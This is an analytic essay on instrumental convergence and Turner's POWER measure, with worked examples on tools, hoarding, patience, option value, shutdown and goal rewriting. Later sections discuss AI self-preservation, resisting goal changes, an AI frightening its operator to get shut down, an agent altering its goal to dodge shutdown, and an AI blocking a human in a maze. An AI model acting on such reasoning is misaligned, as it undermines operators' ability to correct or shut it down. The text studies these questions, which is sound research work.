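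Sometimes a combination of specialised and flexible equipment is better than either alone. The Committee describes electricity companies that use hydroelectric plants, which are expensive to build but cheap to run, for constant demand, and steam plants for the peaks. Suppose each unit of hydro capacity costs 8 a day and nothing to run, while each unit of steam capacity costs 2 a day plus 0.5 for every hour of use. If demand is 150 units for four hours a day and 100 units the rest of the time, an all-hydro system costs 1,200 a day, an all-steam system costs 1,600, and a system with 100 units of hydro and 50 of steam costs 1,000.

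### Subtracting the average leaves the reversal in place

The best-minus-average repair removed the end state's lead because an agent there had only one possible outcome, but it doesn't remove the specialised tool's lead. Suppose there are ten tasks and the agent can use its tool on one of them. If its goal is the specialist's task, the specialised tool gives it 1.0 for doing that task and 0 for any of the other nine, so the average is 0.1 and the repaired score is 0.9. By the same calculation, the specialised tool gets 0.09 on each of the other goals and the general tool gets 0.54 on all of them. Every score has fallen by a tenth, so the break-even weight is still 5/9. The specialised tool keeps its lead because its high score depends on what the agent does with it, not on luck.

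If the specialised tool is useless for every other task, the ranking can depend on how one counts outcomes, because the repaired score subtracts an average over them. An agent with such a tool can either do its one task or achieve nothing. If these count as its only two outcomes, it gets a repaired score of 0.5 on its own goal, while the general tool gets about 0.55 on each of ten goals, so the general tool ranks higher under every weighting. If each failed attempt at another task counts as a separate outcome, the specialised tool again ranks higher when its goal has a weight above 0.6. Subtracting the worst score instead of the average gives a break-even weight of 0.6 with either way of counting.

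### Does "narrow" depend on how the tasks are listed?

Whether a tool looks narrow depends on the list of tasks. If the list is "mine bitcoin" and "do anything else", the miner is good at one task and the graphics cards are good at the other, so neither looks narrower. If every task on the list has equal weight, splitting one task in two can also change which tool ranks higher, even though the tools stay the same. Suppose the general tool leads the specialised one by 0.60 to 0.55 on a list of two tasks. If we then split the task that suits the specialised tool into a morning job and an afternoon job, that tool fits two of the three tasks and leads by 0.70 to 0.60.

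Splitting a task should split its weight. If the morning and afternoon jobs share the original weight of 1/2, the specialised tool still averages 0.55, however they divide it. The ranking changed only because the task's total weight rose from 1/2 to 2/3, and splitting the task is no reason to think it matters more. The 5/9 threshold applies to the total weight of everything the specialised tool fits, however many items that covers.

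Splitting a task sometimes changes which tool ranks higher. "Hashing" includes both mining bitcoin and recovering passwords, and the miner can only do the first. Suppose hashing has 0.6 of the weight. If all of it is mining, the miner leads because it is above its break-even weight of 1/2. If a fifth of it is password recovery, mining has only 0.48 and the graphics cards lead. The list of tasks should therefore be fine enough that each tool does equally well on everything within an item. Splitting the items further then doesn't change the ranking, as long as the weights are split too.

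Whether a tool is narrow still depends on which tasks have weight. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that the RTX 5090 beat Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI300X, two AI chips that cost around $30,000, when the security firm Specops tested them on five password-hashing methods. The H200 is general-purpose compared with the HC1, which runs one model, but it looks specialised compared with the RTX 5090, a gaming card that is also good at cracking passwords.

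Stigler's firm can get the weights from its order book by counting the weeks in which it needs each output. Someone buying a tool for uses they can't yet foresee has no such record, and listing the tasks more carefully won't provide the weights.

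## When does spending give more power than hoarding?

Someone who can't foresee what they will need may prefer to keep their money and buy a tool later. But waiting is a disadvantage if some of their possible goals are urgent.

Suppose one agent has a voucher that expires tonight, and another has the same amount of money in an account locked until next year. Some goals are urgent, such as repairing a dam before tonight's storm, and the rest concern next year. The voucher scores 1 on urgent goals and 0.3 on later ones, because some of what it buys today will still be useful in a year. The locked account scores 0 on urgent goals and 0.9 on later ones.

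The voucher leads by 1 on urgent goals and trails by 0.6 on later ones, so the two positions tie when urgent goals have a weight of

w = 0.6/(1 + 0.6) = 3/8.

If urgent goals have half the weight, the voucher averages 0.65 and the account 0.45. If they have a quarter, the voucher averages 0.475 and the account 0.675.

An agent with ordinary cash can spend today if its goal is urgent and save if it isn't, so it scores 1 and 0.9, and no weighting puts it below the other two. Hoarded cash gives this much power only because its owner is still free to spend it. An owner who keeps the cash past tonight is no better placed than the agent with the locked account.

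### Goals that can't wait

Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Gallow points out that it would be irrational for this agent to hoard resources or develop advanced technology, because that would delay the delivery.

The size of the job matters as well as its urgency. Suppose the agent can fetch each quart on foot in 60 minutes, or spend 300 minutes earning the price of a van and then fetch each quart in 10. For a single quart, walking takes 60 minutes and earning and using the van takes 310. If the goal is to deliver several quarts one after another as soon as possible, the two methods take equally long for six quarts, and the van is faster for seven or more.

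An agent that already has the van is better placed for any number of quarts. Gallow separates the value of having a resource from the case for pursuing it. He says being a billionaire might help him, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. Some people have suggested to him that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources at a much lower cost. He replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the cost low already assumes something about the agent's goals.

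A goal scores whole outcomes, including when things happen, so an agent's attitude to delay is part of its goal. POWER treats delay separately, with one discount rate γ for all goals. Setting γ near 0 therefore has the same effect as putting all the weight on goals for which only early results matter.

### When patience changes the ranking

An early version of the work on POWER, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, includes a pair of positions whose ranking depends on γ alone. From position Q, the agent can settle for good in either of two states on the next step. From position S, it has to pass through one particular state and can then settle in any of three. On the even spread of scores used earlier, Q has POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate. S has POWER of

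(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

The average score on the forced step is 1/2, because the agent has no choice about it, and that step counts for a share 1 − γ of the future. S has more POWER than Q only when γ is above 2/3. The POWER of S is 0.625 at γ = 0.5 and 0.725 at γ = 0.9, although the scores of the individual states have the same distribution in both cases.

The same paper gives a formula for longer waits. If the agent must take ℓ forced steps to reach a position with POWER P, its POWER at the start is (1 − γ^ℓ)/2 + γ^ℓ × P on the even spread. The table shows how patient an agent must be for the wait to give it more POWER than Q.

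| Forced steps | Three options afterwards | Ten options afterwards | Unlimited options afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | γ above 0.67 | γ above 0.41 | γ above 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

After ten forced steps, even an unlimited choice is worth the wait only to an agent with γ above 0.90.

Patience can also lower a position's POWER. As γ rises, the POWER of the state in the left-hand room where the agent can stay falls from 2/3 towards 7/12. S ranks last of the three positions at γ = 0.4, overtakes that state at about 0.46, and ranks second at 0.6 and first at 0.8.

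Different goals can also have different discount rates. Suppose a share u of the weight is on goals with γ = 0.95 and the rest is on goals with γ = 0.3. S leads Q by 0.071 on the patient goals and trails by 0.092 on the impatient ones, so S is more powerful than Q when u is above about 0.56.

As before, that figure depends on the scale. Because POWER averages rewards per future step, a patient goal counts as much as an impatient one with the same weight. Without this averaging, the lead on the patient goals would be 19 times larger and the deficit on the impatient goals would shrink by more than half, so the break-even weight on patient goals would be only about 0.03. Comparing positions across goals with different discount rates requires choosing a scale, and here that choice matters more than most plausible disagreements about the weights.

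Turner and colleagues also ask when an agent's best policy would change as it became more patient, if its reward for each state stayed the same. They find that this can happen only where the agent can choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. For any single goal, the best policy changes a finite number of times as γ rises towards 1. In some environments, however, at every γ below 1 there are goals whose best policy will still change at a higher γ, so even a value like 0.99 is not equivalent to ignoring delay.

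### POWER in a maze

Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI ran experiments in 2022 to see how POWER changes with the discount rate. His agent could move to a neighbouring cell on a grid or stay where it was. He estimated the POWER of each cell by sampling many sets of rewards from the even spread.

On a three-by-three grid, the centre has more POWER than a corner. An agent in the centre is at most two steps from any cell, while an agent in a corner is four steps from the opposite corner. Harris then used a maze with 31 open cells. At γ = 0.01, junctions have the most POWER, corridors have less, and dead ends have the least, wherever they are in the maze. At γ = 0.99, a few central cells have the most.

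Harris compares two junctions with the same number of immediate moves. The first is at least ten steps from the far corner of the maze, while the second is at most seven steps from anywhere in it. The two have about equal POWER at γ = 0.01, but the second, more central junction has more at γ = 0.99. He found the same pattern on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

Harris describes POWER as becoming more concentrated as the agent becomes more patient, but the differences between cells can be small. The colours in his animation run from the lowest to the highest value in each frame, so a small gap can look as striking as a large one. The agent can walk from any cell in this maze to any other. At γ = 0.99, a cell ten steps from the best one has at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, of the best cell's POWER, because the agent could walk there first. Turner and colleagues prove that the gap in POWER between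 two states vanishes as γ approaches 1 if the agent can move between them in both directions. An irreversible move can reduce a patient agent's POWER much more than a reversible one.

In a later experiment from *Instrumental convergence* (2022), Harris and simonsdsuo put two agents with unrelated goals in the same maze. One agent stands for a human and learns its best policies alone. The other stands for a powerful AI and then learns its own best policies while the human's stay fixed.

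At γ = 0.1, the human's POWER is 0.680 when the AI is beside it in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI is at a junction, where the AI has more immediate moves. When the experimenters barred the agents from sharing a cell, these values became 0.640 and 0.651. The ranking reversed, with no change in the weighting of goals, because the AI in the corridor now blocked one of the human's moves.

At γ = 0.99, the AI has the most POWER when the human is in a dead-end corridor and the AI is close enough to block the exit. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, but they did not publish the data for values between 0.9 and 0.99. Harris thinks the AI values being able to block the corridor but prefers to keep its own options open rather than stand in the exit.

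### The economic case for waiting

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions, such as building on a natural area. If the decision-maker will later learn more about what the area is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value, because both choices will still be open then. Someone who replaces every uncertain benefit with its average ignores this value and builds too readily.

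Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give this example in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A factory costs $1,600 and produces one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

Building now is worth $600 on average, after subtracting the cost. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773 today. Waiting is better by $173, even though it gives up the first year's sale, because the investor avoids paying $1,600 for a factory that is worth $1,100 if the price falls.

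This result depends on the investor learning the new price during the wait. If the investor still didn't know it when deciding next year, building then would be worth only $545 today, less than building now. The result also depends on the investor being unable to undo the investment. If the investor could sell the factory for more than $1,480 after the price fell, building now would be better than waiting.

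Waiting can also lose when the opportunity doesn't last:

- **Deadlines.** If the permit to build expires this year, waiting is worth nothing. A less strict deadline works through the benefits that the investor gives up by waiting. If this year's widget sold for more than about $373 instead of $200, and later prices stayed the same, building now would be better.
- **Decay.** Building now is better if a year's delay destroys more than about 22% of the value of waiting. Equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete in storage has this problem.
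- **Rivals.** A 22% chance that a competitor will build first and take the whole market has the same effect as losing 22% of the value for certain.

Decay and rivals change the comparison between the voucher and the locked account in the same way. Suppose there is a one in three chance that someone will empty the account before next year. The account's score on later goals then drops from 0.9 to 0.6, and the break-even weight on urgent goals falls from 0.375 to about 0.23. If the chance is two in three, the account scores 0.3 on later goals, the same as the voucher, and no weighting puts the account ahead.

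When someone has a rival, a binding promise not to spend money can sometimes give them more power than the freedom to spend it. A commenter on Harris's post imagines a buyer and seller negotiating over a used car, both willing to settle for any price between $5,000 and $10,000. If the buyer makes a binding public promise to pay no more than $5,000, the seller does best to accept that price. The buyer can no longer pay $6,000, but he can now get the car for $5,000. Harris replies that whether this kind of sacrifice helps depends heavily on the context. If the seller had already made a binding promise to accept no less than $10,000, the buyer's promise would only lose him the car.

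### More choices later

Gallow finds a bias towards waiting that doesn't depend on the agent learning anything. The agent in his argument already knows what it wants, and only the person trying to predict its behaviour doesn't know this.

In one of his examples, the agent is offered a different prize each day. It can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are five prizes and their scores are drawn independently from the same distribution, the first prize is best for only a fifth of goals, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5.

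Gallow reaches this conclusion for two kinds of agent. One kind chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, and most available plans begin with waiting. The other kind predicts what it will choose later, so it compares today's prize with the best of the others. He cautions that the size of the bias may differ between the two.

In the example, a prize on the fifth day is no worse, on average, than a prize on the first. Suppose some of the weight is on a goal that scores 1 for taking today's prize and 0 for anything else, and the rest is spread evenly. Taking the prize today then ranks above waiting if that goal has more than 3/13 (about 0.23) of the weight.

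Gallow warns that a bias towards choices that allow more choices later is not a bias towards resources, power in the everyday sense, or survival. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most plans begin by playing, so an agent equally likely to adopt any plan would probably play at least once, risking death for more choices later.

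Spending money can also open up more choices than saving it. Someone with savings in a village with one shop may gain options by spending half of the money on a train ticket to a city. Gallow's argument gives no general reason to expect such an agent to keep its savings. It also shows only that some choices are more likely than others, and he notes that a choice can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely.

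### Is a goal already achieved a form of power?

One objection to ranking the voucher above the locked account is that spending uses up power. Once the milk arrives, the agent has what it wanted but can't do more than it could before.

Harris similarly describes an agent that wants only paperclips. It would first build up its POWER, perhaps by turning the planet into computing hardware, which would be useful for many goals. Then it would spend that POWER on making paperclips. Each step towards its final goal would leave it with fewer options if the goal suddenly changed, so Harris concludes that it should end with zero POWER.

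On the even spread, the formula gives the agent's final state a POWER of at least 1/2, not zero, because Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is never lower than a state's average reward. If all the weight were on making paperclips, that state could have a POWER of 1, like the dead end favoured in an earlier example. Harris is right that the agent has almost no options left, and if power is the capacity to bring about different outcomes, the agent has very little power.

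This objection doesn't affect the comparison between the voucher and the account. The comparison takes place this morning, before either agent has acted, so neither score includes credit for a goal already achieved. Each agent can bring about outcomes that the other can't, the voucher holder today and the account holder next year.

The agent with cash has more power this morning than either of them. It averages 0.95 when urgent goals have half the weight. It can't preserve that position by hoarding, because the urgent opportunities disappear tonight whether it spends or not. If it doesn't know its goal by then, it has to choose between spending and hoarding anyway, and spending gives the better average score when urgent goals have more than 3/8 of the weight.

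Another comment on Harris's post suggests that a baby may have more power than an adult, because every decision a person makes rules something out. Harris accepts the reasoning. A baby may well have more possible lives ahead of it, but it has to wait to choose among them. Suppose an adult can settle into any of three permanent careers next year, while a baby has to wait 18 years longer and can then settle into any of ten. On the even spread, and ignoring death, the baby has more POWER only if the yearly discount rate is above about 0.97.

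## Can being shut down or rewritten count as the stronger position?

Under some weightings of goals, being shut down and being rewritten each rank as a stronger position than carrying on, even though shutdown ends an agent's ability to act and rewriting removes its current goal. An agent that spends or hoards resources can still act on that goal later.

### Why staying on usually serves every goal

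Tarsney argues that survival gives an agent more power than death. A destroyed agent can only do nothing, so only one probability distribution over outcomes is open to it. A surviving agent can also do nothing, and if that leads to the same distribution, survival offers everything that death offers and usually more.

Suppose a robot in an office can fetch coffee. When it is off, there is a 0.3 chance that a colleague makes some. When it is on, it can stand still, which leaves the chance of coffee at 0.3, or fetch some, which raises the chance to 0.9. If its goal is for there to be coffee, its best chance of success is 0.3 when off and 0.9 when on. If its goal is for there to be none, its best chance is 0.7 in both cases, so no weighting of these two goals makes being off the stronger position.

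If the robot can also hide the coffee and cut the chance of coffee to 0.05, being on is better for both goals. Tarsney points out that any agent will then accept some risk to get the better position, as long as it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. With these numbers, a robot that wants coffee would accept up to a 2/3 chance of scoring 0 rather than be off for certain, and a robot that wants no coffee would accept up to about 0.26.

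*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) restates the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's older argument that a disabled system makes no further progress towards almost any objective. But the objective may still score above 0, since a colleague may make the coffee. An agent whose work others would finish loses little by being off. Omohundro's argument gives an agent a reason to stay on only if that helps it complete its goal. Tarsney's argument also covers goals the agent can't affect, because staying on doesn't set them back.

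### Where standing still differs from being off

Tarsney says that treating inaction as equivalent to death takes "a modicum of idealization". This idealisation fails for goals that concern whether the machine is running. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to kill itself and which can do so immediately. Self-preservation would be irrational for this agent. Less grim goals can also make self-preservation irrational, such as wanting a room to be silent or a technician to be able to open the machine's casing safely.

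Gallow distinguishes decisions in which two acts could lead to exactly the same outcome from decisions in which the outcomes always differ, if only because their description includes what the agent chose. He thinks real decisions are of the second kind. If so, nothing the robot does while it is on has the same result as being off. Staying on then doesn't give the robot every outcome that being off would, so which position is more powerful depends on how goals are weighted.

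He also proves that an agent with randomly chosen desires is equally likely to prefer either of two acts in a one-off decision. "Randomly chosen" means that every outcome has the same expected score, scores spread symmetrically around that average, and one outcome's score gives no information about another's. So if being on led to a single outcome, half of the goals would favour being off. Being on usually has an advantage because it leads to further choices, as waiting did in Gallow's prize example. If being on lets the agent choose among ten lasting outcomes, and scores are independent and evenly spread, being on is better for 10/11 of the goals.

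A goal that requires shutdown can still outweigh this advantage. Suppose being on scores 0.5 higher than being off, on average, across all other goals, and one goal gives the top score for every step the agent spends off. The weight that goal needs to make the two positions equally powerful depends on how soon a running agent could switch itself off. The table uses a discount rate of 0.9.

| When the running agent can first be off | Its score on the shutdown goal | Break-even weight on the shutdown goal |
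|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.33 |
| Eleventh step | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Third step | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Next step | 1 | Being off never leads |

The last row is the case of Turner's central state, which never has less POWER than the end state beside it.

Staying on can also set back some goals even if the system does nothing. Suppose a storm has cut the mains, and a computer shares a battery with a hospital ward. Even when idle, the computer draws enough power to lower the score on "keep the ward lit" from 1 to 0.9. If being on scores 0.5 higher on the other goals, being off gives more power when the ward has more than 5/6 of the weight. If the computer lowered the ward's score by only 0.01, the threshold would be about 0.98. Tarsney's idealisation can therefore be slightly wrong without affecting the ranking, unless almost all the weight is on goals that staying on sets back.

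A possible goal that favours being shut down or rewritten doesn't refute the usual claim about self-preservation. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the claim influential, meant it to hold for a wide range of goals and circumstances but not for all of them. Such a goal affects a comparison of power only if it has enough weight.

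### Agents that want to be off

A designer could supply that weight deliberately. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have proposed building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Someone who knows that a system has this goal would put all the weight on it, so being off would get the highest possible score. Being on would still rank higher for someone who spreads the weight over everything the same machine might be used for.

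Whether such a system is safe depends on how it can reach the off state. Suppose only its operator can press the switch, and she will press it with probability 0.5 if the system behaves normally and 0.95 if it frightens her. The system then scores 0.95 by frightening her, so it has a reason to do so. If it had its own switch, it would score 1 without involving anyone. Goldstein and Robinson discuss the danger that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down, and argue that their proposal can overcome it.

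*Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes a different design, in which the system's goals place no value on its own continued existence. On this account, such a system has no motive for blackmail, deception or resistance. But removing that value wouldn't by itself change the ranking. An indifferent robot still scores 0.9 on coffee when it is on and 0.3 when it is off. If no goal concerns whether the machine is running, Tarsney's idealisation becomes more accurate, and being on serves every goal at least as well as being off. The proposal therefore includes a second rule, which prevents the system from treating its own existence as something that could vary when planning. This rule affects what the system would choose, but being on would still give it more power.

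Most agents would have several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that self-preservation can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals as a whole, so predicting what the agent will do requires assumptions about its goals and how much each one counts. Suppose an assistant wants to finish a report and also to obey its operator, who has asked it to shut down. If it stays on, it scores 1 on the report and 0 on obedience. If it shuts down, it scores 0.3 on the report, because a colleague will finish part of it, and 1 on obedience. Shutting down is better when obedience has more than about 0.41 of the total weight, where the weights describe how much this one agent cares about each goal.

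### Changing a goal in order to achieve it

Rewriting seems worse than shutdown for an agent's present goal, since the agent keeps running but may pursue a different goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the standard argument for resisting rewriting, which is that a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent still pursue it.

Gallow has an example in which this argument fails. An agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and its only goal is to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing the left button changes its goal to pressing the right one as often as possible, and pressing the right button sets its goal to pressing the left one. The agent can keep its present goal only by pressing the right button every time, and then it never presses the left one. If it presses the left button, it will want to press the right one next, which will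 restore its original goal. It then presses the left button five times in ten presses, so changing its goal is the best way to achieve its original goal.

In a more ordinary case, people would shut an agent down because of its goal. Suppose an agent that wants only paperclips scores 0.9 if it keeps running, but with probability q its operators will shut it down first and it will then score 0. If it changed its goal to making paperclips and staples equally, the operators would let it run and it would score 0.45 on paperclips. Judged by its original goal, the change is worthwhile when 0.9(1 − q) < 0.45, or q > 0.5.

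### How strong is the bias towards keeping a goal?

Gallow nevertheless finds that randomly chosen desires are more likely to favour keeping one's desires than changing them. In his example, the agent first decides whether to keep its desires and then chooses between a and b. If it changes them, the new desires will make it choose a.

Suppose first that the agent cares only about whether it gets a or b. Half of the possible goals favour a, and an agent with one of these is indifferent between keeping its desires and having them changed, because it gets a either way. The other half favour b, which the agent gets only if it keeps its desires. Keeping them is therefore never worse. If an agent has a randomly chosen goal and chooses at random when indifferent, it keeps its desires three times in four.

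Gallow also allows the agent to care about whether its desires change. Getting a with the old desires is then a different outcome from getting a with the new ones. The agent compares one outcome, "change and get a", with the better of two others, "keep and get a" and "keep and get b". "Change and get a" is as likely to beat either of the others alone as to lose to it, but it is less likely to beat both. Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50% likely to keep its desires.

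He gives no exact figure, and his assumptions don't determine one, because they require the three scores to have the same average but not the same spread. If all three have the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3. If the score for changing varies far more than the other two, it will be either well above or well below both, and the probability of keeping falls towards 1/2. If the score for changing hardly varies, changing is best only when both of the other scores are below average, and the probability of keeping rises towards 3/4.

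Changing one's desires resembles Turner's end state because it settles the later choice in advance. A goal that scores "change and get a" at 1 and both alternatives at 0 again has a break-even weight of 1/7, if the rest of the weight is spread evenly.

The bias would be stronger if the agent faced more choices after keeping its desires, and weaker if the new desires usually led to the same choices as the old ones. Gallow doesn't claim that agents are more likely to keep their desires in every decision, and he says he can't tell how often they would face decisions like this one. But he thinks an agent inclined to keep its desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change them.

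### A rewrite that does better on some goals

In Gallow's example, the change doesn't give the agent more options, but a rewrite might also bring new resources. Suppose a company offers to rewrite a general assistant to care only about medical research, and then to give it a laboratory. The assistant scores 0.4 on every goal if it is left unchanged, but 0.9 on medical goals and 0 on the rest if it is rewritten, because it will then never work on anything else.

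If medical goals have a share w of the weight, the unchanged assistant averages 0.4 and the rewritten one averages 0.9w. They tie when

w = 0.4/0.9 = 4/9,

or about 0.44. With half the weight on medical goals, rewriting leads by 0.45 to 0.40. With 0.3 of the weight on them, it trails by 0.27 to 0.40. The threshold rises with the unchanged assistant's score, reaching 7/9 if that score is 0.7. It falls to 2/7 if the unchanged score is 0.4 but the laboratory's discoveries also give the rewritten assistant 0.2 on the other goals.

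The specialised tools discussed earlier produced thresholds in the same way, but a tool's owner keeps their goal and can put the tool down. The rewritten assistant could still do its old office work, but it no longer has that goal. If each goal were scored by the best result the assistant could physically reach, it would get 0.9 on medical goals and at least 0.4 on the others, and rewriting would give more power under every weighting. POWER and Tarsney's comparison both assume that an agent will keep pursuing its current goal. When a rewrite is an option, the score has to be what the agent will actually reach after the rewrite.

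### Old goals or new ones?

The ranking also depends on which goal we use to score the positions. The assistant's original goal might be medical or something else, such as keeping the office running.

| Goal used to score both positions | Unchanged | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal, if not medical | 0.4 | 0 |
| Original goal, if medical | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Goal after rewriting | 0.4 | 0.9 |

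Rewriting always ranks first if positions are judged only by the goal the assistant has afterward, because the company chose that goal and gave the assistant a laboratory for it. If a captor persuades a prisoner to want only to stay in the cell, the same method makes the cell look like the ideal position, because staying there scores 1 under the new goal, whatever the prisoner wanted before.

If each position is scored by whatever goal the agent has there, comparing two positions means comparing scores on different goals, so the result depends on how the two scales relate. This scoring also favours goals that are easy to satisfy. An agent could get the top score in almost any circumstances by changing its goal to something already true.

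In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter concluded that an agent will resist changes to its goal if it foresees their effects and judges the future by its current goal. They also concluded that an agent they call hedonistic, which judges the future by the goals it will have then, will modify itself.

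A commenter on Rhys Southan's post about *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* wrote the two rules as sums over future steps. Let V₀(s) be the score of state s on the agent's current goal, and let Vₜ(s) be its score on the goal the agent has at step t. The first rule maximises V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …, and the second maximises V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + ….

Suppose an agent that scores 0.4 per step can immediately adopt a goal that is already satisfied, after which it will do nothing for its old goal. Over ten steps, staying unchanged gives a total of 4 under either rule, while changing gives 0 under the first rule and 10 under the second. The commenter says that agents following the second rule would immediately give themselves very easy goals if they could.

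The first rule doesn't always favour keeping a goal. Another commenter describes an agent that wants to make paperclips and not kill anyone. If the agent can't make more paperclips by killing people, it would act the same after dropping its goal of not killing, so the two positions tie. Once killing someone would produce more paperclips, keeping the whole goal is better by the agent's current standard.

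### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal, even if keeping it would help achieve it. Their argument concerns means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines its subject in almost the same words. Means-rationality differs from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The usual argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality, because it is meant to apply to agents with any goals.

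They call the difficulty the timing problem. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. Nobody offers her any on Monday, and that night she abandons the goal. On Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. According to the argument, she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

A commenter on Southan's post objects that Ronya could count the failures in advance. If she keeps her goal, she will never refuse cake, and if she abandons it, she will refuse once. Southan replies that refusing would be a failure by the standard of that goal, but she would no longer hold the goal when she refused. He adds that cake isn't the best example for the point.

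Another reply uses Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and the wall will remain unpainted. The critic says Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal at that moment and keeping it is a necessary means to achieving it. On this view, she is irrational even if she doesn't count as having failed on the second day, when she no longer has the goal.

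Southan, Ward and Semler anticipated this kind of objection. They accept that an agent normally violates means-rationality by ensuring that it will later lack the means it needs, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If Marian threw away her paint on the first day, she would still want a blue wall on the second and be unable to paint it. Giving up the goal instead would leave her with no desire for a blue wall, so there would be no goal for her to fail at.

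This exception is hard to defend if a goal is something the agent wants to happen. Marian's goal is for the wall to be blue, not to avoid failing at whatever she wants at the time, and on the first day she knows that both choices leave the wall unpainted. Sharadin's account of instrumental reasons supports the critic up to a point. On that account, Marian has a reason to do something if it promotes one of her goals, and pressing the button promotes the goal she has on the first day. Southan doesn't deny this, and he says that preserving a goal usually makes achieving it more likely and is usually instrumentally rational. He denies only that abandoning a goal is irrational.

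So if the blue wall is the yardstick, pressing the button still scores 1 and not pressing it scores 0. Southan disputes the inference that any rational agent would therefore press the button. Some of his critics reply that an agent may care about its goal as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, and would refuse to have it changed just as he would have refused to be turned into a murderer. Southan grants that such agents are possible, and finds it plausible that AI systems would be among them. But he objects that this is an extra assumption about how an agent values the future, and that the original claim was supposed to hold for agents quite unlike humans.

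That assumption matters when someone uses a ranking to predict whether the assistant would accept the company's offer. An assistant that wants to keep the office running will refuse if it values the future by its present goal, since it scores 0.4 if left unchanged and 0 if rewritten. If it cares about a goal only while it has that goal, the same scores don't predict a refusal. The company can make a separate comparison, weighting the goals by how much each matters to its business. If medical research has more than 4/9 of that weight, the company will rank the rewritten assistant higher even if the assistant would refuse.

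## Which comparisons come out the same under every weighting?

The company and its assistant can rank the same two positions differently because neither position scores higher on every goal. One position *dominates* another if it serves every goal at least as well. No weighting can then rank it lower, because a weighted average can't be lower when none of the scores is. One position dominates another exactly when its option set contains the other's, including every chance of an outcome that the other offers.

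### When one option set contains another

An agent that can have x or y for certain can also choose between them at random with any probabilities, so its option set includes every mixture of x and y. Its position therefore dominates one that offers only a fair coin toss between x and y. It doesn't dominate one that offers only a lottery with a 0.45 chance each of x and y and a 0.1 chance of z, because an agent that wants only z scores 0.1 from that lottery and 0 from choosing between x and y.

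Containment is enough for dominance because the larger set includes whatever an agent would pick from the smaller one. It is also necessary, as a geometric argument shows. With three outcomes, every lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three certain outcomes. An option set is a shape in that triangle with no dents or gaps, because an agent that can reach two lotteries can also randomise between them. If a lottery lies outside the shape, a straight line can separate the two. A goal whose scores rise from the line towards the lottery ranks that lottery above everything in the shape. With more than three outcomes, a plane or hyperplane replaces the line.

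Suppose an agent can give any one of x, y and z a chance of 0.8, leaving 0.1 for each of the others. Another position offers only one fixed lottery, which gives x, y and z chances of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. The agent can make any single outcome more likely than the fixed lottery does. But every lottery the agent can reach gives z a chance of at least 0.1, so the fixed lottery is outside its option set. The separating goal scores x and y at 1 and z at 0, so the fixed lottery scores 0.95 and the agent's best option scores 0.9.

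Tarsney uses this argument to prove that an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the larger of two nested sets. If the agent above gained the fixed lottery as an extra option, it would score 0.05 more on the separating goal and no less on any other. It would also score more on goals close to that one, because changing each score by less than 0.025, half the lead, can't cancel the lead. Tarsney assumes that the agent's goal has some chance of falling in any region of possible goals, however small. So the larger set is never worse, and there is always some chance that it is strictly better.

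Comparing chances one event at a time can miss a failure of containment. Suppose one position offers three lotteries over x, y and z, with chances (0.8, 0.2, 0), (0, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0, 0.8), and a second offers only (0.8, 0, 0.2). The first position can make any one outcome, or one of any two, at least as likely as the second can. Yet under a goal that assigns 1 to x, 0 to y and 0.5 to z, the second position's lottery has an expected value of 0.9, while the best of the first position's three has 0.8.

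### Guaranteed gains and small costs

A menu of x, y and z contains a menu of x and y, but someone who likes x best gains nothing from the longer menu. Tarsney's stronger relation requires the smaller option set to lie inside the larger one without touching its edge. Unless an agent is indifferent between all outcomes, the larger set then contains a slightly better lottery than the agent's favorite in the smaller set, made by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

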